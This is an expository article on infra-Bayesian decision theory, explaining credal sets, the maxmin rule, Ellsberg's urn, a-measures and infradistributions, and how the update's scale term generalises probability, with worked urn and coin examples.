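# Non-additive stand-ins for probability in infra-Bayesian decision theory

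## Sets of probabilities and worst-case expected payoff

Infra-Bayesian decision theory is a mathematical theory of belief and choice for an agent that cannot assign a single probability to everything it is unsure of. It represents the agent's belief as a set of weighted probability measures, and the agent ranks its options by the lowest expected payoff that any member of the set gives. To learn from an observation, the agent uses a rule that divides by the gap between a best-case and a worst-case payoff (the scale term for short), whereas Bayes' rule divides by the probability of the observation.

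Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, and Alex Appel, who writes online as Diffractor, published the theory in 2020 as a series of posts. In the first, Diffractor and Vanessa's *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, Appel credits Kosoy with almost all of the ideas and theorems and himself with the proof sketches and the writing. They wanted to repair a weakness of Bayesian learning, which is that its strongest guarantees assume realizability. *Embedded Agency* (2019) defines this as the condition that the agent's prior gives the true environment at least some probability. An agent that is part of the world can hardly meet that condition, because the world contains the agent itself and possibly other agents that are even more complex, so the true environment may lie outside every hypothesis the agent can compute with. Kosoy's solution, which she explained in a 2021 interview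 on the podcast AXRP, is to allow hypotheses that describe only part of the world. One example is the hypothesis that every second bit in an infinite sequence is 0. A single probability distribution, however vague, would also commit the agent to some prediction about the remaining bits. The set of all distributions that make the hypothesis certain captures it exactly and lets the remaining bits be anything, even a sequence that no computer could produce.

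### Additivity and Bayes' rule

An ordinary probability distribution P gives every event a number between 0 and 1. These numbers are additive, meaning that if A and B cannot both happen, then P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B). For events that may overlap, P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B), which Edalat, Di Gianantonio and Farjudian (2026) call modularity in *A Domain-Theoretic Foundation for Imprecise Probability and Credal Sets*.

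Because probability is additive, an expected payoff is the sum of a part from inside an event A and a part from outside it. If several options differ only in what they pay when A happens, changing their common payoff outside A moves all their expected payoffs by the same amount, without changing their ranking. A Bayesian deciding what to do if A happens can therefore ignore what happens outside A.

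Bayes' rule rests on the same law. After the observation L, the new probability of A is P(A and L) / P(L), and the division brings the total probability on L back up to 1. Suppose an urn holds 30 red, 30 black and 30 yellow balls, and someone draws a ball and reports that it is not yellow. The report had probability 2/3, so the probability of red rises from 1/3 to (1/3) / (2/3) = 1/2. When the agent is weighing a hypothesis H against its negation, additivity also supplies the divisor:

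P(L) = P(H) · P(L given H) + P(not H) · P(L given not H).

### An urn with an unknown composition

Now let the agent know less. The urn still holds 90 balls and 30 of them are still red, but the other 60 are black and yellow in an unknown proportion. This is the three-colour urn of the American decision theorist Daniel Ellsberg. Write t for the probability of black. Then

P(red) = 1/3, P(black) = t, P(yellow) = 2/3 − t,

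with t anywhere from 0 to 2/3.

When the prize is the same, many people choose to bet on red rather than black, and many of the same people choose "black or yellow" over "red or yellow". No single distribution fits both choices. The first requires P(red) > P(black). By additivity, the second requires P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow), and so P(black) > P(red). Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, concluded that it is impossible to infer meaningful probabilities from such choices, even roughly. He also held that the behaviour is deliberate and orderly, and that a simple decision rule describes it.

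One can describe such an agent by replacing the single distribution with a credal set, a closed convex set of probability distributions that together represent one state of belief. Convex means that the set contains every mixture of its members, and closed means that it contains its limit points. For the urn, the credal set is the line of distributions given by varying t. With 90 actual balls, t moves in steps of 1/90, and convexity adds the distributions between those steps. The idea is much older than infra-Bayesianism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* describes a long history of such models, and Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, cite work by Isaac Levi (1980) and Peter Walley (1991) as foundations.

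Each event now has a lower and an upper probability instead of a single one. These are the smallest and largest probabilities that members of the credal set assign to it.

| Event | Probability at a given t | Lower | Upper |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| black | t | 0 | 2/3 |
| yellow | 2/3 − t | 0 | 2/3 |
| red or black | 1/3 + t | 1/3 | 1 |
| red or yellow | 1 − t | 1/3 | 1 |
| black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

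Neither the lower nor the upper probabilities are additive. Black and yellow each have lower probability 0, but "black or yellow" has lower probability 2/3. Black and yellow each have upper probability 2/3, but "black or yellow" also has upper probability 2/3, which is less than their sum. A weaker law still holds, which is that the upper probability of an event equals 1 minus the lower probability of its complement. For black, that is 1 − 1/3 = 2/3.

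Lower and upper probabilities are both capacities, which are set functions that are 0 on the empty set, 1 on the whole space and never fall when the set grows. Ordinary probabilities are the additive capacities. A capacity is a convenient summary of a credal set, but it can lose information. Suppose a second urn is known to contain equal numbers of red and black balls, while yellow makes up anything from none to half of the total. Red and black then each have a probability between 1/4 and 1/2. A ticket that pays 1 on red, 1/2 on yellow and nothing on black has an expected payoff of 1/2 under every member of the credal set, because red and black are always equally likely. Someone who had only the lower and upper probabilities could not rule out a mix of 1/4 red, 1/2 black and 1/4 yellow, under which the expected payoff would be 3/8. Lower and upper probabilities cannot express the belief that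 red and black are equally frequent, so the theory takes sets of distributions as basic.

### The maxmin rule

Given a credal set, an agent can rate each option by its worst-case expected payoff, that is, the smallest expected payoff over all members of the set, and choose the option with the highest rating. This is the maxmin rule. For a bet that pays 1 if it wins and 0 otherwise, the worst-case value is simply the lower probability of winning:

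- The bet on red is worth 1/3, whatever t is.
- The bet on black is worth 0, at t = 0.
- The bet on red or yellow is worth 1/3, at t = 2/3.
- The bet on black or yellow is worth 2/3, whatever t is.

The agent prefers red to black, and "black or yellow" to "red or yellow", a pattern that no single distribution could produce. The worst t is 0 for one bet and 2/3 for another, so the agent does not choose one distribution and then optimise against it. The two bets in each pair have the same payoff on yellow, so a Bayesian could ignore the yellow balls when comparing them. But that shared payoff determines which bet the maxmin agent prefers. It would rather win on red than on black if yellow pays nothing, but would rather win on black if yellow pays a prize.

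In her master's thesis, *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, Kosoy (2024) works through the two-urn version of the puzzle, which uses prices instead of ratings. One urn has 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other has 100 balls in unknown proportion. A bet pays $100 if it wins. People usually value red and black equally within each urn but pay less for bets on the unknown urn. If the credal set for the unknown urn lets the probability of red range from 0.4 to 0.6, the worst-case expected payoff is $40 for a bet on red and $40 for a bet on black. These prices sum to $80, whereas prices based on any single distribution would have to sum to $100.

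The rule is severe. In the three-colour urn, it values a bet on black at 0, the same as a bet on green, a colour the urn does not contain. Part of this severity comes from the choice of set. An agent with any reason to think that at least a tenth of the balls are black should exclude distributions that give black a probability below 1/10, which raises the bet's value to 1/10. The rest comes from judging each option by the expected payoff it guarantees. The agent reasons as if it were playing against an opponent who picks the distribution after seeing the agent's choice. Diffractor and Vanessa call this opponent Murphy. Kosoy adds in the thesis that Murphy need not exist. Murphy stands for the agent's aversion to the part of its uncertainty that has no probabilities, which economists call Knightian uncertainty after Frank Knight.

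The standard justification for the rule comes from *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (1989), by the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler. It lists conditions on an agent's preferences under which the agent behaves as if it ranks options by their minimum expected utility over a closed convex set of priors. Most of the conditions, such as transitivity and continuity, are familiar from Bayesian theory. The key condition is certainty-independence, a weakened independence axiom: if the agent prefers f to g, it must also prefer a mixture of f with a constant payoff to the same mixture of g with that constant, and conversely. Classical independence requires this for mixtures with any option. The urn shows why that is too strong: the agent prefers the bet on red to the bet on black, but the preference reverses when each is mixed half and half with a bet on yellow. The bet on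 red then pays 1/2 on red and on yellow, which is worth 1/6 in the worst case, while the bet on black pays 1/2 on black and on yellow, which is worth 1/3. Gilboa and Schmeidler also show that the agent's preferences determine the set of priors uniquely, provided the agent is not indifferent between all options.

The last ticket also shows hedging. A bet on black and a bet on yellow are each worth 0, but half of each together is worth 1/3, because the holder receives 1/2 whenever the ball is not red. Choosing between the two bets with a fair coin has the same effect if the opponent must fix t before the toss. A Bayesian never gains by randomising, but Kosoy notes in her thesis that under a credal set a random decision can be strictly better than every deterministic one.

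Kosoy requires credal sets to be closed and convex for a practical reason. An option's worst-case expected payoff over any set of distributions is the same as over the smallest closed convex set containing that set. Adding the mixtures and limit points therefore never changes a decision, and adding them at the start prevents two different sets from representing the same belief.

### Adding a guaranteed payoff

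Credal sets are enough for an agent that chooses a complete plan in advance, but updating them causes a problem when the agent chooses again after an observation. The obvious way to update is to apply Bayes' rule to each distribution in the set separately. Kosoy explained on AXRP that this is not dynamically consistent, meaning that the agent may then prefer a different choice from the one it planned.

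Diffractor and Vanessa use a coin toss to illustrate the problem. An agent sees a fair coin land, says "heads" or "tails", and receives a reward. There are two possible environments, COPY and REVERSE HEADS, and the agent has no probabilities for them. In COPY, it gets 1 for naming the side the coin shows and 0 otherwise. In REVERSE HEADS, it gets 1/2 whenever the coin lands tails, whatever it says; when the coin lands heads, it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

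When shown tails, the agent should say "tails", since this helps in COPY and does no harm in REVERSE HEADS. If it also says "tails" when shown heads, its expected payoff is 1/2 in COPY and 3/4 in REVERSE HEADS. If it instead says "heads" when shown heads, its expected payoff is 1 in COPY but only 1/4 in REVERSE HEADS. Saying "tails" in both cases is therefore better, because its worst-case expected payoff is 1/2 rather than 1/4.

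Now the coin lands heads. Both environments gave this probability 1/2, so Bayes' rule leaves the agent with two environments in which heads is certain. Saying "heads" earns 1 in COPY and 0 in REVERSE HEADS, and saying "tails" earns 0 and 1. Both answers have a worst case of 0, and the reason for preferring "tails" has vanished. The procedure has thrown away what each environment would have paid had the coin landed tails, namely an expected 1/2 in COPY and 1/4 in REVERSE HEADS. The remedy is to leave the probability of heads at 1/2 in each environment and to carry these amounts along:

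| Answer to heads | COPY | REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| "heads" | 1/2 + 1/2 = 1 | 0 + 1/4 = 1/4 | 1/4 |
| "tails" | 0 + 1/2 = 1/2 | 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4 | 1/2 |

The numbers again match those of the original plans, and "tails" is the better answer. But the amounts carried along depend on what the agent would have done on tails, even though the coin landed heads. If it had planned to say "heads" on tails, COPY would have paid nothing there, and the carried amounts would be 0 and 1/4. The worst cases would then be 1/4 for answering "heads" and 0 for answering "tails", so "heads" would be the better answer.

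This is why infra-Bayesianism attaches a number to each measure. An a-measure is a pair (m, b), where m is a non-negative measure whose total need not be 1 and b is a guaranteed payoff of at least 0. A payoff function f assigns each outcome a payoff between 0 and 1. The a-measure's value for f is m(f) + b, where m(f) is the sum (or integral) of f weighted by m. Aryal and colleagues, who built a small working agent on this basis, write m as λμ, where μ is an ordinary probability distribution and λ is a scale factor. They describe b as the value of the branches that observation has ruled out. An ordinary distribution is the special case with λ = 1 and b = 0.

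### Infradistributions

For a set of a-measures (m, b), the worst-case expectation E(f) is the lowest value of m(f) + b over the set. An infradistribution is a set of a-measures for which E behaves like an expectation. The set must be non-empty, closed and convex, and it must contain every a-measure that could be added without lowering E(f) for any f. These requirements don't change E, but they ensure that only one set represents each belief. E must also be continuous, so that a small change in the payoffs makes only a small change in the value. Finally, E must be normalised, with E(0) = 0 and E(1) = 1 for the constant payoffs 0 and 1. This condition replaces the rule that probabilities sum to 1. Diffractor and Vanessa also allow measures with negative parts, but these matter only in intermediate steps.

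The coin gives a small example. Once it has landed heads, two states remain: c, in which the answer "heads" pays, and r, in which the answer "tails" pays. The COPY pair puts mass 1/2 on c and has b = 1/2; the REVERSE HEADS pair puts mass 1/2 on r and has b = 1/4. Together they give E(0) = 1/4 and E(1) = 3/4, so they are not yet normalised. To normalise them, subtract E(0) = 1/4 from each b and then divide everything by E(1) − E(0) = 1/2, which is the scale term of this observation. The result is mass 1 on c with b = 1/2, and mass 1 on r with b = 0, so that

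E(f) = the smaller of f(c) + 1/2 and f(r).

No credal set yields this formula, because under a credal set, halving every payoff halves the worst-case expectation. Here the answer "tails", which pays 0 in c and 1 in r, is worth 1/2 both before and after its payoffs are halved. The formula also violates certainty-independence. An option that pays 0.4 in c and 0.6 in r is worth 0.6, so it is preferred to "tails". Halving the payoffs of both, which amounts to mixing each with a constant 0, reduces that option's value to 0.3, and "tails" is then preferred. The added b therefore takes infradistributions outside the class of preferences that Gilboa and Schmeidler characterised. An infradistribution is called crisp if a credal set alone can represent it, and the three-colour urn is an example.

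The function E contains everything that the set does. Every infradistribution yields a function E on payoff functions that is

- concave: a mixture of two payoff functions is worth at least the same mixture of their values;
- monotone: raising a payoff never lowers the value;
- normalised and continuous, in the senses above.

Conversely, every function with these properties comes from exactly one infradistribution. The function E obtained from a set is concave because it is the minimum of the values m(f) + b, each of which is linear in f apart from the constant b. It is monotone because no m has negative parts. In the other direction, the set recovered from E consists of every pair (m, b) for which m(f) + b is at least E(f) for all f. Geometrically, these pairs are the flat surfaces that never dip below the graph of E, and a concave graph is the lower edge of the flat surfaces above it. This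 correspondence is called Legendre–Fenchel duality.

For the urn the function has a short formula. Red contributes a third of its payoff, and the worst t puts the remaining 2/3 on whichever of black and yellow pays less:

E(f) = f(red)/3 + (2/3) · the smaller of f(black) and f(yellow).

It gives the worst-case expected payoff of all four bets. A bet on black and yellow together pays 1 for either colour, so its worst case is 2/3. A bet on black alone or yellow alone pays 0 for the other colour, so its worst case is 0.

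Aryal and colleagues distinguish two ways of combining beliefs. In a classical mixture, the agent has weights for the beliefs and uses them to average the worst-case expectations. In a Knightian mixture, it has no weights and takes the smallest worst-case expectation. Suppose the agent faces either the three-colour urn or an urn with equal numbers of all three colours. A bet on black has a worst-case expectation of 0 with the first urn and 1/3 with the second. If a fair coin decides which urn the agent faces, the bet is worth the average, 1/6. If the agent has no idea which urn it faces, the bet is worth 0.

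In this correspondence, ordinary probability distributions are the infradistributions whose E is linear, meaning that the value of a mixture always equals the mixture of the values. In terms of sets, nLab's *infra-Bayesianism* describes infradistributions as generalising credal sets, which in turn generalise probability distributions. Linearity also makes the values of bets additive. If events A and B exclude each other, a bet on "A or B" pays exactly what the bets on A and on B pay together, so a linear E gives it the sum of their values. A merely concave E need not, and then the value of a payoff inside an event cannot be separated from the payoffs outside it.

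## The scale term of an event

Suppose the agent learns that an event L has happened and must choose between options that differ only in their payoffs inside L. Unlike a Bayesian, an infra-Bayesian agent cannot rank them at once, because E requires a payoff for every outcome, including those L has ruled out. Kosoy and Appel supply the missing payoffs with an outside payoff g, a function that gives what the agent would have received in each outcome outside L. The rest of the update follows from this step and the requirement that the result be normalised.

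### Gluing payoffs together

Let L stand both for the event and for its indicator, the function that is 1 on outcomes in the event and 0 on all others. Gluing f to g gives the function

f★g = L·f + (1 − L)·g,

which equals f inside the event and g outside it. (The event matters too, although this short notation leaves it out.) For the urn and the event "not yellow", f★g pays f(red) on red, f(black) on black and g(yellow) on yellow.

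The raw update of f is E(f★g), the value, before anyone draws a ball, of a plan that yields f if L happens and g if it does not. It is therefore the old worst-case expectation restricted to plans that agree with g outside L, and it adds no new beliefs about the world. In the coin example above, g was the reward that the agent's answer to tails would have earned.

### Shifting and dividing

The raw update is not normalised. A payoff of 0 throughout L has the raw value E(0★g), and a payoff of 1 throughout L has the raw value E(1★g), and these are seldom 0 and 1. Because E is monotone, every other f has a raw value between them. Subtracting the lower number from every raw value makes the worst payoff score 0, and dividing by the gap makes the best payoff score 1:

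updated value of f = [E(f★g) − E(0★g)] / [E(1★g) − E(0★g)].

The divisor is the scale term,

P^g(L) = E(1★g) − E(0★g).

Kosoy and Appel call the scale term the probability of L relative to g. They add that when g is not 0, the term is better understood as a measure of how much the agent cares about L, because it is the gap between the best and worst scores the agent could secure, given how things go outside L.

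The payoffs 0 and 1 that fix the new scale are hypothetical. Even if the largest payoff available inside L is 1/2, the scale term still uses the full range from 0 to 1. It depends on the belief, the event and g, but not on the options the agent has after L occurs.

Every option gets the same subtraction and the same division, so neither step changes the ranking. An agent that only needs to choose an option can use the raw update. The division is still useful because values otherwise tend to shrink towards 0 over a long series of observations, just as the probability of a long history does.

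For an ordinary distribution P, the formula reduces to Bayes' rule. Write P(f) for the expected payoff of f. By additivity,

- E(f★g) = P(L·f) + P((1 − L)·g),
- E(0★g) = P((1 − L)·g),
- E(1★g) = P(L) + P((1 − L)·g).

The term with g cancels from the numerator and the divisor, leaving P(L·f) / P(L). With 30 balls of each colour, the event "not yellow" has a scale term of 2/3 whatever a yellow ball would have paid. The updated value of f is the average of f(red) and f(black).

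### The urn when the ball is not yellow

With the unknown mix of black and yellow balls, the worst-case expectation was

E(f) = f(red)/3 + (2/3) · the smaller of f(black) and f(yellow).

Someone draws a ball and reports that it is not yellow. Let g = 0, so that a yellow ball would have paid nothing. Then f★g pays 0 on yellow, the smaller of f(black) and 0 is 0, and

E(f★g) = f(red)/3.

Setting f to 0 gives E(0★g) = 0, and setting it to 1 gives E(1★g) = 1/3. The scale term of "not yellow" is therefore 1/3, and the updated value of f is f(red).

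The payoff on black has dropped out. If yellow pays nothing, the worst composition for any plan is 60 yellow balls and no black ones, so a ball that is not yellow must be red. The scale term of 1/3 is the probability of "not yellow" in that urn. More generally, when g = 0, the scale term of an event is E(L), the value of a bet on the event, because E(0) = 0. For a credal set, this is the lower probability of the event.

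The method that failed in the coin example applies Bayes' rule to each member of the credal set. Here it gives red a probability of (1/3) / (1/3 + t) given "not yellow", which falls from 1 when there are no black balls to 1/3 when there are 60. The two methods can disagree about what to choose, as they do when one ticket pays 0.6 on red and nothing otherwise, and another pays 0.5 on red or black and nothing on yellow.

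| Ticket | Value before the draw | After "not yellow", with the scale term | After "not yellow", Bayes' rule for each member |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 on red | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 on red or black | 1/6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Before the draw, the agent prefers the first ticket. With the scale term, it still does after learning that the ball is not yellow, whereas the member-by-member method makes it switch. By then the second ticket is certain to pay 0.5, while the first may have only one chance in three of paying 0.6. Many people would want the second ticket. The agent wants the first because its plan protected it against an urn with 60 yellow balls, and the update keeps that protection even though the ball is now known not to be yellow. Whether this is sensible depends on whether the plan made in advance is the right standard for the later choice.

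### The same update on a-measures

The update can also act directly on the set of a-measures. The value of the pair (m, b) for the glued function is

m(L·f) + m((1 − L)·g) + b.

Only the first term depends on f. The raw update therefore keeps the part of m that lies inside L, written L·m, and adds the expected payoff from outside L to the guaranteed payoff b. The shift and the division then give the complete rule:

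(m, b) becomes (L·m, b + m(0★g) − E(0★g)) / P^g(L).

m(0★g) is the payoff from outside L according to this measure. E(0★g) is the lowest value of b + m(0★g) in the set, so it is the largest amount the agent can subtract from every pair without making any guaranteed payoff negative. The division applies to both parts of the pair. One then adds, if necessary, limit points and any pairs that leave E unchanged, so that the result is again the one set that represents its belief.

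In the coin example, m(0★g) was 1/2 for COPY and 1/4 for REVERSE HEADS, the shift was 1/4 and the scale term was 1/2. For the urn with g = 0, each member of the credal set starts with b = 0 and mass 1/3 on red, t on black and 2/3 − t on yellow. Removing the yellow part and dividing by 1/3 leaves mass 1 on red and 3t on black. The total mass ranges from 1 to 3, so most of these measures are not probability distributions. The measure for t = 0 always gives the worst case, because the others only add mass on black, and extra mass can only raise a value. The update has therefore turned a wide credal set into a single distribution that is certain of red, even though the report "not yellow" is more likely the more black balls the urn holds.

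The important difference from Bayes' rule is that all the measures share one divisor. *elementary infra bayesianism*, an informal explanation of the theory, gives the example of someone looking for a phone in a dark room, with two priors for where it is and no probabilities for which prior is right. A blinking light provides evidence. With g = 0, the update multiplies each prior by the likelihood of the light at each position, then divides both results by the smaller of the probabilities that the two priors gave to the evidence. The post treats this as Bayes' theorem applied to each prior separately, with an odd denominator that makes little difference because both share it.

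The size of the denominator does not affect the ranking of options, but using the same denominator for every prior does. Suppose one prior gave the light probability 0.2 and the other gave it 0.8. Applying Bayes' rule to each separately would give both posteriors a total mass of 1, whereas dividing both by 0.2 gives them masses of 1 and 4. An option's value is then the smaller of two numbers, its expected payoff under the first posterior and four times its expected payoff under the second. The second posterior determines the value only if it rates the option at less than a quarter of what the first does. The prior that predicted the light better therefore loses influence to the other, while a Bayesian with weights on the two priors would shift weight towards it. This happens because setting g = 0 treats the absence of the light as the worst possible outcome, so a pessimistic agent gives more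 influence to the prior that made the light less likely.

### Observations that are only more or less likely

Seeing a light in a dark room is more likely from some positions than from others, but it does not divide them into possible and impossible ones. The same formulas cover this case if L is a likelihood, a function that gives each outcome x the probability L(x) of the observation when x is the true outcome.

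We can see why by adding to each outcome a mark that records whether the observation occurred. Given x, the mark is "yes" with probability L(x). "The mark is yes" is an ordinary event, so the sharp update applies to it. A plan's payoff is f(x) if the mark is yes and g(x) if it is no, so its expected payoff at x is L(x)·f(x) + (1 − L(x))·g(x), which is f★g again. The construction assumes that the agent knows L(x) exactly. If the agent has no probabilities for how reliable the light is, that uncertainty has to go into the description of the outcomes.

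Suppose the person reporting the draw never errs about red and black balls, but calls a yellow ball "not yellow" one time in ten. Then L is 1 on red and on black and 1/10 on yellow. With g = 0,

E(f★g) = f(red)/3 + (2/3) · the smaller of f(black) and f(yellow)/10.

The scale term is 1/3 + (2/3)(1/10) = 2/5. After the update, a bet on red is worth (1/3) / (2/5) = 5/6, and a bet on black is still worth 0. If the error rate is e instead of 1/10, the scale term is (1 + 2e)/3. It falls to 1/3, the value for a reliable report, as e goes to 0. At e = 1, the person says "not yellow" whatever the colour, so the scale term is 1 and the update does not change the belief.

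Likelihoods also avoid a technical problem with sharp events. When there are infinitely many outcomes, the theory defines E only for continuous payoff functions, and gluing two continuous functions along a sharp boundary usually creates a jump. This happens with the event "the phone is in the left half of the room", because positions just left and just right of the middle are arbitrarily close together. A likelihood that changes smoothly across the middle avoids the jump. Sharp events cause no problem when no outcome inside the event is a limit of outcomes outside it, or vice versa. The event that an infinite history begins with a given finite history meets this condition if there are finitely many possible actions and observations, so an agent that updates on what it has done and seen so far can use sharp events throughout.

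### Why the scale term is a capacity

When g = 0, the urn's scale terms are its lower probabilities, which are not additive. The scale term still has the weaker properties of a capacity for every infradistribution and every fixed g with values between 0 and 1. The proof worked out here uses only normalisation and monotonicity.

The empty set contains no outcomes, so gluing either 1 or 0 to g returns g, and the scale term is E(g) − E(g) = 0. For the whole space, gluing replaces g everywhere, so the scale term is E(1) − E(0) = 1.

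Now let A be an event and B a larger event that contains it. To keep the two apart, write the event beside the star:

- 1★(A)g is 1 on A and g elsewhere, while 1★(B)g is 1 on B and g elsewhere. They differ only on the part of B outside A, where the first is g and the second is 1. Since g is at most 1, the second function is nowhere smaller, and monotonicity gives E(1★(B)g) ≥ E(1★(A)g).
- 0★(A)g and 0★(B)g differ only on the same part, where the first is g and the second is 0. Since g is at least 0, monotonicity gives E(0★(B)g) ≤ E(0★(A)g).

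Going from A to B therefore cannot lower the best-case value or raise the worst-case value. The gap between them cannot shrink, so P^g(B) ≥ P^g(A). It also follows that every scale term lies between 0 and 1. The same argument works for likelihoods, with "L(x) is at least as large at every x" in place of "B contains A".

This does not depend on concavity, but it does depend on the bounds on g. Take three outcomes x, y and z, and a credal set made up of two distributions and their mixtures. The first distribution puts 9/10 on x and 1/10 on z, and the second puts 1/2 on y and 1/2 on z. Let g be 10 on y and 0 on z, and extend E to such payoffs in the obvious way. For the event {x}, the best case pays 1 on x and 10 on y. It is worth 9/10 under the first distribution and 5 under the second, so its worst-case value is 9/10. The worst case pays 0 on x and 10 on y and has value 0, so the scale term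 of {x} is 9/10. For the larger event {x, y}, the best case pays 1 on x and on y, which is worth only 1/2 under the second distribution. The worst case again has value 0, so the scale term drops to 1/2. The large payoff on y had kept the second distribution from determining the minimum, and enlarging the event removed that payoff. The scale term is therefore guaranteed to be a capacity only if payoffs lie between 0 and 1 outside the event as well as inside it.

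### A scale term of zero

The update is undefined when the scale term is 0, because it divides by that term. In that case E(0★g) and E(1★g) are equal. Every f★g lies between 0★g and 1★g, so by monotonicity every option inside L has the same worst-case value, and the agent has no basis for choosing among them.

Kosoy and Appel describe the same situation in terms of a-measures. A pair in a set is minimal if it cannot be obtained from another pair in the set by adding a term that never lowers the value of any payoff function. E depends only on the minimal pairs. They prove that normalisation fails exactly when the raw update produces a set with a single minimal pair, of the form (0, b), which has no mass and consists only of a guaranteed payoff.

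The argument is short when the minimal pairs have bounded mass, so that some pair attains the lowest value. A pair is worth its total mass plus b for the constant payoff 1, and b for the constant payoff 0. If a minimal pair with the lowest total of mass and b had positive mass, the set's value for the payoff 1 would be greater than this pair's b, and so greater than the set's value for the payoff 0. But the two values are equal, so the pair must be (0, b), where b is the lowest guaranteed payoff in the set. Any other minimal pair (m′, b′) would have b′ at least as large as b, so it would be (0, b) plus extra mass and extra guaranteed payoff. Such an addition never lowers a value, so (0, b) is the only minimal pair. In the game against Murphy, this means Murphy has a reply that holds the agent to b whatever the agent does inside L.

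Bayes' rule is also undefined for events with probability 0, but a credal set with g = 0 has this problem with more events, since it takes only one member that gives the event probability 0. Suppose the ball drawn from the urn is black. The members of the credal set give this probabilities up to 2/3, so it is not very surprising. But the member with t = 0 gives it probability 0, so the scale term is 0 and the update is undefined.

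The failure also affects choices. Suppose the agent may take or leave a prize of 1 if the ball drawn is black, and gets nothing if it is red or yellow. Before the draw, both plans have a worst-case value of 0, so they tie under the maxmin rule. Yet taking the prize is better under every member of the credal set except one, where the plans are equally good. An agent could break such ties by preferring an option that is never worse and sometimes better, but it would have to add that rule to the theory.

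The problem disappears if the agent knows that at least one of the 90 balls is black. Then t is at least 1/90, the scale term of "black" is 1/90, and the updated value of f is f(black), as it should be. A lower bound of 1/10 or one in a million would give the same updated value. Knowing only that t is greater than 0 is not enough, because a credal set contains its limit points and t = 0 is one of them.

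A different outside payoff can also make the update possible. If red and yellow would both have paid 1, "black" has a scale term of 1 − 1/3 = 2/3, even with t = 0 in the set. When every member of a credal set gives the event probability 0, however, the scale term is 0 for every g, because the two glued functions differ only on the event and so have the same worst-case value. An agent that weighs several hypotheses can still update if at least one of them gives the event a positive scale term, because the hypotheses with a scale term of 0 drop out.

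## How payoffs outside the event change the number

In the urn, the event "black" has a scale term of 0 if the other two colours pay nothing and 2/3 if they both pay 1. Both numbers are correct, because an event has a scale term for each assignment of payoffs outside it. For a credal set, these terms fill the whole range from the lower to the upper probability. The derivations here use only the definition of the scale term and the properties of E.

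### From the lower to the upper probability

Let the outside payoff be the same number c everywhere outside L, with c between 0 and 1. The best-case function 1★g then pays 1 inside L and c outside, which amounts to a sure payoff of c plus a further 1 − c if L happens. A member P of the credal set gives it the expected payoff c + (1 − c)·P(L). This is lowest for the member that makes L least likely, so

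E(1★g) = c + (1 − c) · lower probability of L.

The worst-case function 0★g pays c outside L and nothing inside, so its expected payoff under P is c·(1 − P(L)). This is lowest for the member that makes L most likely, so

E(0★g) = c − c · upper probability of L.

Subtracting the second from the first gives

P^g(L) = (1 − c) · lower probability of L + c · upper probability of L.

When g is a constant c, the scale term moves linearly from the lower probability at c = 0 to the upper probability at c = 1. In the game against Murphy, if c = 0, the best-case plan pays only when L happens, so Murphy makes L as unlikely as he can. The worst-case plan pays nothing whatever he does. If c = 1, the best-case plan always pays 1, and the worst-case plan pays only when L fails, so he makes L as likely as he can.

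The formula also holds when L is a likelihood, with P(L) as the expected likelihood under P. By this formula, a footnote in *elementary infra bayesianism*, the post about the phone in the dark room, is wrong to give the same scale term for g = 1 as for g = 0. The footnote correctly starts from 1 minus the smallest value of 1 − p(L), where p(L) is the probability that prior p gives to the light, but it then simplifies this to the smallest p(L) instead of the largest. If the two priors give the light probabilities 0.2 and 0.8, the divisor is 0.2 for g = 0 and 0.8 for g = 1. Dividing by 0.2 when g = 1 would value a sure payoff of 1 at 4.

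The post also misreads the case g = 1. In its simulation, the curve for the prior that predicted the light badly rises steeply, which the post treats as a gain for that prior. The rise comes from the guaranteed payoff b, which the post spreads over the curve as extra density. With the probabilities 0.2 and 0.8, the bad predictor ends up with mass 1/4 and b = 3/4, and the good predictor with mass 1 and b = 0. A large b makes a pair less likely to be the worst case, so the bad predictor has lost influence. It determines an option's value only if its expected shortfall from the top payoff of 1 is more than four times the good predictor's. With g = 0, the good predictor lost influence instead.

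### The urn with three payoffs on yellow

Suppose again that someone draws a ball from the three-colour urn and reports that it is not yellow. The lower probability of this event is 1/3 and the upper probability is 1, so the scale term is 1/3 for c = 0, 2/3 for c = 1/2 and 1 for c = 1. For the updated values, put the payoff c on yellow into the formula for the urn:

E(f★g) = f(red)/3 + (2/3) · the smaller of f(black) and c.

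This is 0 when f is 0 and (1 + 2c)/3 when f is 1. There is nothing to subtract, and dividing by the scale term gives

updated value of f = [f(red) + 2 · the smaller of f(black) and c] / (1 + 2c).

| Payoff on yellow | Scale term | Updated value of f | Bet on red | Bet on black | 1/2 on red or black |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | f(red) | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 1/2 | 2/3 | f(red)/2 + the smaller of f(black) and 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/4 |
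| 1 | 1 | f(red)/3 + 2f(black)/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 |

If yellow pays nothing, the worst urn for every option has no black balls. If yellow pays 1, it has 60 black balls and no yellow ones. The update turns the credal set into a single distribution in each case, but the two distributions are very different. The scale term of 1 in the last row also differs from a probability of 1. A Bayesian learns nothing from an event that was certain, but this agent's value for a bet on black rises from 0 before the report to 2/3 after it.

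A small payoff on yellow can change which ticket the agent prefers. Of the two earlier tickets, one paying 0.6 on red and the other 0.5 on red or black, the agent preferred the first when yellow paid nothing. If yellow would have paid c, the updating formula gives the first ticket 0.6/(1 + 2c) and the second (0.5 + 2c)/(1 + 2c), as long as c is at most 1/2. The second is therefore better once c exceeds 1/20. With c = 1, the tickets are worth 0.2 and 0.5, the same as when Bayes' rule is applied to each member of the set separately. The two methods differ on a bet on black, which is worth 2/3 with c = 1 but 0 under the member-by-member method, because one member has no black balls.

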